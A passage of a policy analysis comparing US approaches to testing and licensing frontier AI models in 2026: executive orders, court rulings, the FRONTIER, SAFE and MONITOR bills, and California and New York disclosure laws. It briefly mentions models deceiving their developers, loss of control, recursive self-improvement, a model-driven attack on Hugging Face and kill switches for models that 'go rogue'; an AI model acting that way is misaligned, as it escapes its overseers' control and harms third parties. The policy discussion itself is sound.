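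Companies can't count on this result. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. Earlier in the year, another court had refused to pause the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, reluctant to manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Lawsuits are also slow. Lin blocked parts of the Pentagon's action early on, but her full ruling came six months after Hegseth's post, whereas Fable was back on sale after 18 days.

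The June directive, the government's most forceful step against a model in 2026, relied on a statute that removes the usual way of challenging it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the comment and court-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger can still argue that a directive violates the Constitution or goes beyond the export law. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, made the second argument, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

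### Nobody has to report to Congress

In their August letter, the senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That is a reasonable way to handle secrets, but officials have no legal duty to answer a letter from five senators. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't properly oversee programs without seeing their terms or the authority officials claim for them.

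The administration's best answer is that Congress could do much more without passing a new law. Committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund a program. The Brennan Center called Congress "missing in action," and the majority that ran it deserves most of the blame. Democrats swept the midterm elections in November 2026, so from January they should have more power to demand the framework. But committee oversight depends on which party is in charge and tends to disappear when one party controls both Congress and the White House, while a legal duty to report would apply whichever party won.

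Officials can notify Congress without giving it all the information the law requires. Under the law at issue in Anthropic's case, the defense secretary must tell certain congressional committees which milder steps he considered, and why they would not work, before he labels a supplier a security risk. Hegseth sent six identical notices to committees, and none included that explanation.

Congress learned little from those notices, but Lin cited the missing explanation as one of her reasons for finding the designation unlawful. A court could therefore enforce the reporting duty even though the committees had not.

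### A request can work like an order

The Center for American Progress imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refusing the Democratic National Committee, and keeping both decisions secret. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current arrangements the public would have no reliable way to find out.

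Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials involved, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for a broad release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks, before the administration had finished its framework. But his complaint about unwritten requirements still holds, because a company that doesn't know the standard has to please the officials deciding its case.

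The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she publicly urged those companies to reconsider their ties with gun groups. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

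The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if its account was true. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they can't coerce it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. To tell the difference, courts consider:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
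- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

Lutnick clearly had power over OpenAI when he spoke with Altman about GPT-5.6, since he had just used export controls against its main rival. There is little other evidence about whether he pressured the company. OpenAI described its decision as cooperation, and no public transcript shows how Lutnick phrased his request or whether he mentioned consequences.

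A bigger obstacle is that *Vullo* is about speech. Lutnick's reported worry was hacking, and it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The precedent would fit much better if officials delayed a model because they disliked its answers about politics, or because its developer had criticized the president. The Center for American Progress fears the first case, since officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release.

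Anthropic's court victory over the Pentagon shows that courts can stop retaliation. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She did not believe the official explanation that Anthropic might sabotage its own models, partly because the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after the ban. The ruling is the best reply to the fear of coercion, because it means that voluntary arrangements are still subject to constitutional limits.

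But Anthropic had public posts by the president and the defense secretary as evidence, and a company that receives only a phone call has much less. A company that benefits from favoritism has no reason to sue, and one that officials left off a list may never learn why. Even a company with a good case may not win compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

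### The case for flexible executive action

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach at a security conference in August. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it finished the rulemaking process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wanted an adaptable structure for companies and officials to share information and respond to problems.

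Executive action has the advantage of speed, although forty-eight hours is an exaggeration. Officials finished the August framework in 60 days, while an ordinary rule can take years. Ball, who has no particular loyalty to the current system, thought in June that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. In September, OpenAI released Astra, which was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6.

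Tests also have to change as the models do. Biden's order used computing power as its main threshold, and Ball points out that a capability requiring enormous computing power today will require far less in a year or so. If Congress had put a fixed number in a statute in 2023, dangerous models could by now fall below it, and correcting the number would take another act of Congress. Hacking tests also become outdated quickly, because a simulated attack that most models can complete no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones.

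Agreements make it easier to keep parts of testing secret. A company can negotiate who sees its unreleased model, and the NSA can update a classified benchmark without a public proceeding. This is a good reason to keep test questions and unreleased models secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the steps in a review secret.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the June order "an important step," according to VKTR. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that a licensing system is unnecessary because NIST and CAISI already work with the industry, and developers have shown they will take part. Liu, who wants a statute eventually, also credits voluntary processes with getting companies to help write rules instead of fighting them. A developer that trusts its testers may show them problems that a law would not have required it to disclose.

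Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft order in May while admitting that review would slow down participating companies and that a secret benchmark would let officials pick winners. They thought the threat of hacking justified these drawbacks. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure after a crisis, which was "a recipe for overreach." The Fable directive came less than three weeks later and fits that description fairly well, but Trump had signed the order by then, and it did not prevent the directive.

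**The president answers to voters.** The best-known version of this argument is in *Presidential Administration*, a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice. The article argues that presidential control of agencies can make government more accountable, because people know who the president is and can hold him responsible for what agencies do. Few voters could name the head of NIST or the NSA. By this logic, an independent AI agency might be less accountable than the White House.

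However, Kagan's argument depends on her claim that presidential control makes it easier to see who is making decisions. Voters can't judge the framework because they aren't allowed to read it. They also didn't choose Sacks, who secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary terms while others pushed for mandatory review, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. A presidential election is also a very imprecise way to decide how good at hacking a model must be before the NSA should review it.

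The last argument for flexibility is that a statute could lock in bad tests. Liu warns that an AI bill can become outdated before it leaves committee. But Congress does not have to write the tests itself. Since 1962, federal law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations," and has left trial design to companies and regulators. In 2014, Congress gave NIST a continuing role in the cybersecurity framework and kept the standards voluntary. It could similarly decide who tests AI models, by what deadline, and who gets the results, and leave the benchmark to the NSA.

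Flexibility is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but not a good reason to go without one. The White House itself wants a federal AI law. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, told Fox News that he hoped Congress would pass the administration's national AI framework in 2026.

### What three existing laws keep secret

A statute would not necessarily bring the process into the open, though its supporters often assume it would. Representative Lori Trahan said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned," as Nolan reported. Several federal programs already review private or secret material under a statute, and some of them are very hard to see and question.

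The closest comparison to AI testing is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury. It looks for national security risks when foreigners buy or invest in American businesses. Like the NSA, it reviews a company's confidential plans against a deadline, often using classified intelligence. It also began without a statute. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. In 1988 Congress gave presidents the power to block deals, and in 2007 it wrote the committee into law.

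CFIUS still works mostly in private. Its yearly public report gives totals, such as 233 full notices and 109 shorter declarations in 2023, but doesn't describe what the committee learned about each company. Courts can't review the president's decision to block a deal, but they can require a fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have had a chance to see and respond to the unclassified evidence.

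Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court by statute in 1978. Its judges decide whether the government may conduct certain kinds of surveillance, mainly of suspected spies and terrorists, and they usually hear only the government's side. In 2006 the court began approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public could read the statute but did not know the court was interpreting it this way until Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders in 2013. Two years later Congress ended the bulk program and required officials to publish as much as they safely could of the court's significant opinions.

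Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much more open than federal testing of AI models. After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 30 days to post its review documents, including a summary that covers disagreements among its own staff. Outside experts also discuss some applications at public meetings. A company has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett raised the idea of a similar licensing system for AI after Mythos appeared, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

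| | CFIUS | Surveillance court | FDA drug approval | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | Companies' filings and the intelligence about buyers | Applications, most orders and sensitive parts of opinions | Trade secrets and, usually, applications the company has not announced | The benchmark, the threshold and, so far, the framework |
| What officials must publish | Yearly totals by country and industry, and the president's decisions | Yearly statistics and as much of the significant opinions as is safe | Reviewers' documents after approval | Nothing |
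| Who else sees more | Congress, in briefings | Intelligence and judiciary committees, and sometimes outside lawyers the court appoints | Outside advisers, and committees of Congress that ask | Whoever the administration chooses |
| Who can appeal | The companies, mostly over procedure | The government, and companies that receive orders | The applicant, and others who can show the decision harmed them | Nobody, under the order itself |

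The right to appeal does little for people outside these processes. Someone under surveillance will probably never know about it unless the government uses the evidence against them in court. A company that loses business because CFIUS approved a rival's deal generally cannot challenge the approval. Even at the FDA, opponents of an approval have to show that it harmed them. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it could not show this. A hospital that wants to know why it wasn't a trusted partner could face similar problems under an AI statute, unless Congress gave it a right to ask.

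### A statute and a duty to disclose are separate choices

The surveillance court is the clearest evidence that a statute alone does not bring openness. The court operated under a statute for 37 years before officials had to publish its important opinions, and they had published very few until then.

Officials can also disclose information without a statute. President Clinton's 1993 order requires the White House office that reviews regulations to keep a public log of its meetings with outsiders, and presidents of both parties have kept that order for over thirty years. In 2025, without a new law requiring it, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters to drug applicants, which it had long treated as confidential. CAISI's reports on Chinese models likewise come from the president's AI Action Plan. Trump could therefore add a publication requirement to Order 14409 at any time.

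A statute could provide steady funding, settle the question of legal authority, bind companies that don't want to take part, and penalize those that break the rules. A Brookings article, for example, calls for mandatory audits by certified outsiders, with criminal and civil penalties for serious violations. But the public wouldn't necessarily learn anything about a model from these measures.

A badly written statute could make testing more secret. By law, the filings that companies send to CFIUS are exempt from FOIA. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection, a group like Protect Democracy would have a much weaker case for obtaining testing records than it has now, when the government has to stretch a cybersecurity law to withhold them.

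The wording of a disclosure duty affects how much officials can withhold. The words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan left them free to withhold some of CAISI's findings on Chinese models. The FDA, by contrast, must post specified documents within 30 days. A similar duty for AI could require the tester to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's public release, send the classified details to the intelligence committees, and explain in general terms anything it left out. A president could order all of this, but a later president could cancel the order, and a court probably wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. A later president couldn't cancel a statute, and courts could enforce it if Congress gave someone the right to sue.

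Supporters of a statute should therefore be careful about asking Congress simply to codify Order 14409. Codification would make the order last longer, and a few changes could make it mandatory. But the benchmark would still be classified, the NSA's director would decide which models were covered, and officials would not have to report to Congress or the public. Carson, who asked for codification in June, presumably wants more than this, since his group has also campaigned for the framework's release.

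## What bills in Congress would put into law

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The three most serious proposals on frontier models took shape only in November and December, and each would do well more than write Order 14409 into law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

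*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds a similar structure in all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ on who should do the testing and whether a company needs permission to release a model.

### FRONTIER: outside verifiers check the company's plan

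FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the lead sponsor of the July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was his main partner. The July text relied on safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will find and reduce the worst risks from its models.

Under the July version, the largest developers would need ongoing assessments by an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal license. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, these verifiers would judge whether a company's framework did enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one still in development.

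A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers and receive incident reports. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary of the July bill, this official would have 180 days to complete three sets of rules after public comment. One set would cover the minimum contents of a framework, and another would cover the licensing of verifiers.

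Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The bill still relies on private verifiers and is the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

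A rule might require every framework to address biological weapons but let the company decide how much help a model may give someone who wants to make one. The verifier would then judge whether that limit was good enough. This arrangement resembles the audits in the September accord, except that a verifier would need a federal license and could presumably lose it for careless work.

### SAFE: federal testers inside the companies

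The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use would fill a gap in Order 14409, whose review would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face.

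The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Had it been law in July, Hugging Face would probably have found it much easier to sue OpenAI, though a court would still have had to decide what counts as unintended.

SAFE also goes further than the other bills in regulating the speed of AI development. CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. This is much more power than CAISI has now, since it cannot currently make a company fix a software bug. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the new powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

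In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "due process". The announcement does not mention regular reports to Congress or publication of the government's test results. If the final bill left these out, the public would learn more about the companies' plans than about what federal testers found.

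### MONITOR: no release without approval

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Licensed private verifiers would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could not release it until the government approved. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called it promising to have "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted a law to require them at every company.

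Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, although the White House denies that companies need its permission. A refusal under MONITOR would normally count as a final agency action, which the company could challenge in court. Informal requests like the one over GPT-5.6 are much harder to challenge.

### How the three bills compare

Some of the answers below may change because SAFE is still a discussion draft and Trahan published a summary of her revision before its text. The table's entries on court review give the ordinary rule for agency decisions, but Congress can expand or limit that review in any bill.

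| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Licensed private verifiers |
| Which models? | Frontier models; the July version put the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Advanced models headed for release |
| Does release need approval? | No | No license, but the model must meet federal standards | Yes |
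| Who can block a model? | The government; in the July version, the commerce secretary in an emergency | The commerce secretary | The government, by refusing approval |
| What must be disclosed? | In the July version, companies' frameworks, transparency reports and serious incidents, though not all of it publicly | Companies' frameworks and incidents, with "increased transparency" | Schiff's stated aim in September was for monitors to report risks |
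| What appeal is there? | Ordinary court review of an order | Sponsors promise "due process"; ordinary court review | Ordinary court review of a refusal |
| What happens to state laws? | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |
| When do duties begin? | The July version allowed 180 days for the main rules | Emergency powers almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | After the regulator has set up licensing |

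Each bill's effect depends heavily on how it defines the models it covers. A threshold based on revenue would go out of date more slowly than one based on computing power and would spare start-ups, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. The July version of FRONTIER had three tiers of developer and defined the top one by revenue and spending on development.

The right to go to court mostly helps companies. If the government approved a dangerous model, a hospital that feared an attack would have trouble showing that the approval had harmed it, for the same reasons that outsiders struggle to challenge drug approvals. Congress could help by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it approves, blocks or clears a model.

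### One model under SAFE and MONITOR

Heron, the imaginary model from the section on Order 14409, shows how government testers differ from licensed verifiers. Suppose its developer, Northgate, finishes training it in March 2029 and wants to sell it in May. The dates and some of the smaller steps are invented.

**Under SAFE**, federal evaluators already work in Northgate's offices. They test Heron in early March, before Northgate's engineers start using it for their own work. They find that it can break into a power company's network without help and that its safeguards rarely stop it. Heron doesn't meet the federal standard, so Northgate spends three weeks training a better filter. The evaluators repeat the test in April, and Heron passes. Northgate doesn't need a license, so it can launch in May unless the commerce secretary decides Heron is still too dangerous.

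**Under MONITOR**, Northgate takes Heron to a licensed verifier, here called Alder. Alder runs its own tests in March and finds the same problem. Northgate fixes the filter, Alder tests it again and writes a report, and Northgate asks the regulator for approval. Northgate would have to wait for an answer even if Alder had found nothing wrong. If the regulator refuses in May, Northgate can improve Heron and reapply, or sue.

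Suppose the testers miss the attack. Under SAFE, the mistake is made by government officials, and Congress can question their department. Under MONITOR, the regulator depends on Alder's work, so it may approve Heron without knowing about the attack. If Northgate chooses and pays Alder, Alder also has the same conflict of interest as the auditors under the September accord. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself or retesting a sample of models.

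MONITOR has the advantage of separating the tester from the official who decides. Under SAFE, one department would write the standards, test the model and block it. A commerce secretary who disliked Northgate could pressure the evaluators, although a written standard would make an unfair result easier to prove in court.

Placing ten CAISI evaluators at each of five companies would cost $17.5 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per evaluator. CAISI's entire annual budget is about $15 million. Verifiers could charge the companies rather than rely on government funding, which is one reason the idea appeals to legislators.

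Under FRONTIER, a verifier would check whether Northgate's framework dealt adequately with hacking. Northgate would not need approval, and no federal standard would limit how good at hacking Heron could be. If the framework was weak but the danger was not imminent, the July version's emergency power would not have applied.

### Four other proposals

**The Hawley–Blumenthal bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in the testing before deploying such a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

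The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for oversight. Within 360 days, Congress would get a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a group that fears AI could cause human extinction, approves of the bill's serious treatment of superintelligence and notes that even nationalization is an option. The bill is vague about what permanent rules should look like, but of these proposals it is the clearest about keeping Congress informed.

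Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), ran to more than 250 pages, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, the bill would have written CAISI into law and put it in charge of licensing verifiers. The bill would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, over six times its present budget, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

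In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this applied to laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The draft would have made CAISI permanent, but its testing program would have been voluntary for companies.

**The September Senate draft.** Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these details from a Reuters report. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and lets people it injures sue if it doesn't. The bill appears to be the one that Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating.

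Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

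The Kill Switch Act would give the government a dedicated power to do what it did to Fable in June through export controls, though the bill is not really about testing. That power would do little about an open-weight model once thousands of people had downloaded copies.

### What California and New York already require

Two states have passed disclosure laws while Congress has debated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it, bringing it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

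| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Broadly the same companies |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar information about safety |
| How fast must they report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
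| Which state office oversees this? | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 requires large developers to include in their report on a new model a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue them if they don't. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

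Neither law requires the government to test anything or companies to get approval before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks.

The public has gained something from SB 53, which made it illegal for the largest American developers to ignore the safety frameworks they had already published voluntarily. Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. Companies can meet most of the law's requirements for a new model with the system cards they were already publishing.

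In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could compare the release with the framework because OpenAI had published both the framework and an account of the model. Nobody outside the government can make a similar comparison with the August framework.

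SB 53 still lets companies decide how to describe their own tests. The brief mention of government testers in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview may well satisfy the law. Companies can also black out trade secrets and security details, though they must explain in general terms what they removed. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary.

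California's definition of a serious incident is narrow as well. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer count without any injury. The attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack. The July version of FRONTIER, the federal bill that would have replaced California's law, was stronger on this point. It listed "loss of control" without requiring an injury, so it would probably have covered the attack.

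*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California carries it out will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The state already plans to go further. On November 18 it released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that called for emergency shutdown orders, independent monitors in AI labs, and power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on the recommendations.

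### What industry says

Companies have wanted a single national rule for years. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws in return for their voluntary cooperation with the federal government. All three main bills would instead add federal duties and let states go further, so a company could meet the federal standard for a model and still break a California law.

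Complying with different state laws is a burden, but so far a modest one, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Congress could also reduce that burden without overriding state laws, for example by letting one incident report satisfy both federal and state requirements. A single national rule makes more sense if it is strong, which the voluntary testing in the June draft is not.

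Delay is a bigger worry, especially under MONITOR. Waiting for approval would reduce American companies' lead over Chinese developers, who would have to wait only if they wanted to sell in the United States. Congress could set a deadline for decisions, but it would have to choose whether a model can be released if the regulator misses it. Allowing release would let dangerous models through when the regulator is understaffed, while blocking release would let the regulator stop a model by doing nothing.

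In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. If Hashim is right, the draft fits poorly with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process.

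### Civil liberties

Of the three approaches, licensing is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. If courts decide that releasing a language model is a form of speech, requiring approval first would look like a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken, which courts view with great suspicion. The Cato Institute flagged the free-expression implications of the June draft for closer study, even though that draft did not require approval before release.

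The Supreme Court has allowed some reviews before publication, under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down Maryland's system for approving films and held that a censor must decide quickly, prove that the film is unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a court. A licensing law for AI would be legally safer if it met similar conditions. It would also be safer if it dealt only with what a model can do, such as break into a network, because the government has a much stronger case for stopping a working cyberattack than for stopping an opinion.

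SAFE raises a privacy problem because federal evaluators inside an AI company might be able to see logs of users' conversations, which can include medical questions, business plans and confessions. The evaluators could do most of their work on test accounts. Congress could forbid them to look at customers' data without a warrant, and bar them from sharing anything they happen to see.

Both SAFE and MONITOR would also give a political appointee or the appointee's staff formal power to stop a product. People who distrusted Lutnick's handling of Fable and GPT-5.6 may not want to give his office more authority. But a written standard would limit how officials used that authority, provided the law also made them explain their decisions.

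### Safety groups and the 18-month wait

Safety and consumer groups mostly complain that the bills do too little. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate its minimum demands in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules.

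FRONTIER fails the first of these tests, while SAFE appears to pass all three. MONITOR passes the last two, and its approval requirement would let the government insist on a standard even if a company objected.

Some advocates prefer FRONTIER's looser approach. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the July version "the best proposal (so far)", as quoted in Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. He wanted a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve the tests if verifiers that repeatedly missed serious problems lost their licenses.

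Critics also found practical gaps in the July version. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill established its new regulator in a single line of the definitions but gave it a long list of jobs. Another post there, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticized the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The July version would have let employees report an incident confidentially but given them no new protection if their employer found out and fired them.

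The main complaint about SAFE is that it would start too late. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, they would begin on September 1, 2028. Anthropic released four generations of its top model between April and November 2026. Hashim and colleagues quote Paul Christiano, whom Transformer had listed among CAISI's staff in July, as putting the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three. If he is even roughly right, the models for which the standards matter most could arrive before the standards take effect.

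This objection has two reasonable replies. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, so the government could still act in the meantime. CAISI would also need time to hire and train evaluators, write standards and hear from the public, because rushed standards could block harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

But only the binding standards clearly need most of the 18 months. CAISI has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements since 2024, so Congress could require companies to provide access from the first day. Incident reports could begin within a month or two, because the companies already have to prepare them for California. The emergency power is also less useful without regular testing, since the secretary can't halt a model over a danger that nobody has found.

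### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported. In early December the main proposals stood as follows:

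- **FRONTIER:** The July version went to committee. Trahan released the summary of her revision on November 19. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though she says they are still talking.
- **SAFE AI Act:** The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. They have not yet formally introduced it.
- **MONITOR:** Schiff announced its introduction on December 3.
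- **Hawley–Blumenthal bill:** It has been pending in the Senate since September 2025.
- **June Obernolte–Trahan draft:** Its authors replaced it with the July version of FRONTIER.
- **September Senate draft:** The negotiators were still far from a deal in October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** It is pending in the House. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

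Every bill that hasn't passed will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, so MONITOR has only a month left to pass in its current form. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their own in the weeks after the election, but little time remains for that.

Democrats will then control both chambers, which gives the three main bills a much better chance of a hearing. Committee chairs decide which bills advance, and Trahan already sits on Energy and Commerce. But Democrats may not agree on a bill. They have proposed many competing plans, and they would have to choose between government testers and private verifiers before they could pass anything.

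They will also need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump could veto whatever passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. He signed the September accord, but earlier that month he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". Binding standards would be harder for him to accept than voluntary promises, although a serious AI accident could change his mind quickly.

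SAFE is in the best position here because one of its sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican from Utah. She said the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so support for state laws isn't limited to Democrats. Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

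State laws are likely to be the hardest part of any deal. The July version of FRONTIER would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. By December, all three main bills would let stronger state laws stand, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But the White House has spent a year trying to limit state regulation, and many Republicans may want such limits in return for their votes.

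Replacing state laws with federal duties could be worthwhile if the federal duties were strong and began before the state laws stopped applying. If a bill overrode SB 53 on the day of enactment but its federal duties began 18 months later, companies would have fewer obligations during those 18 months than they have now.
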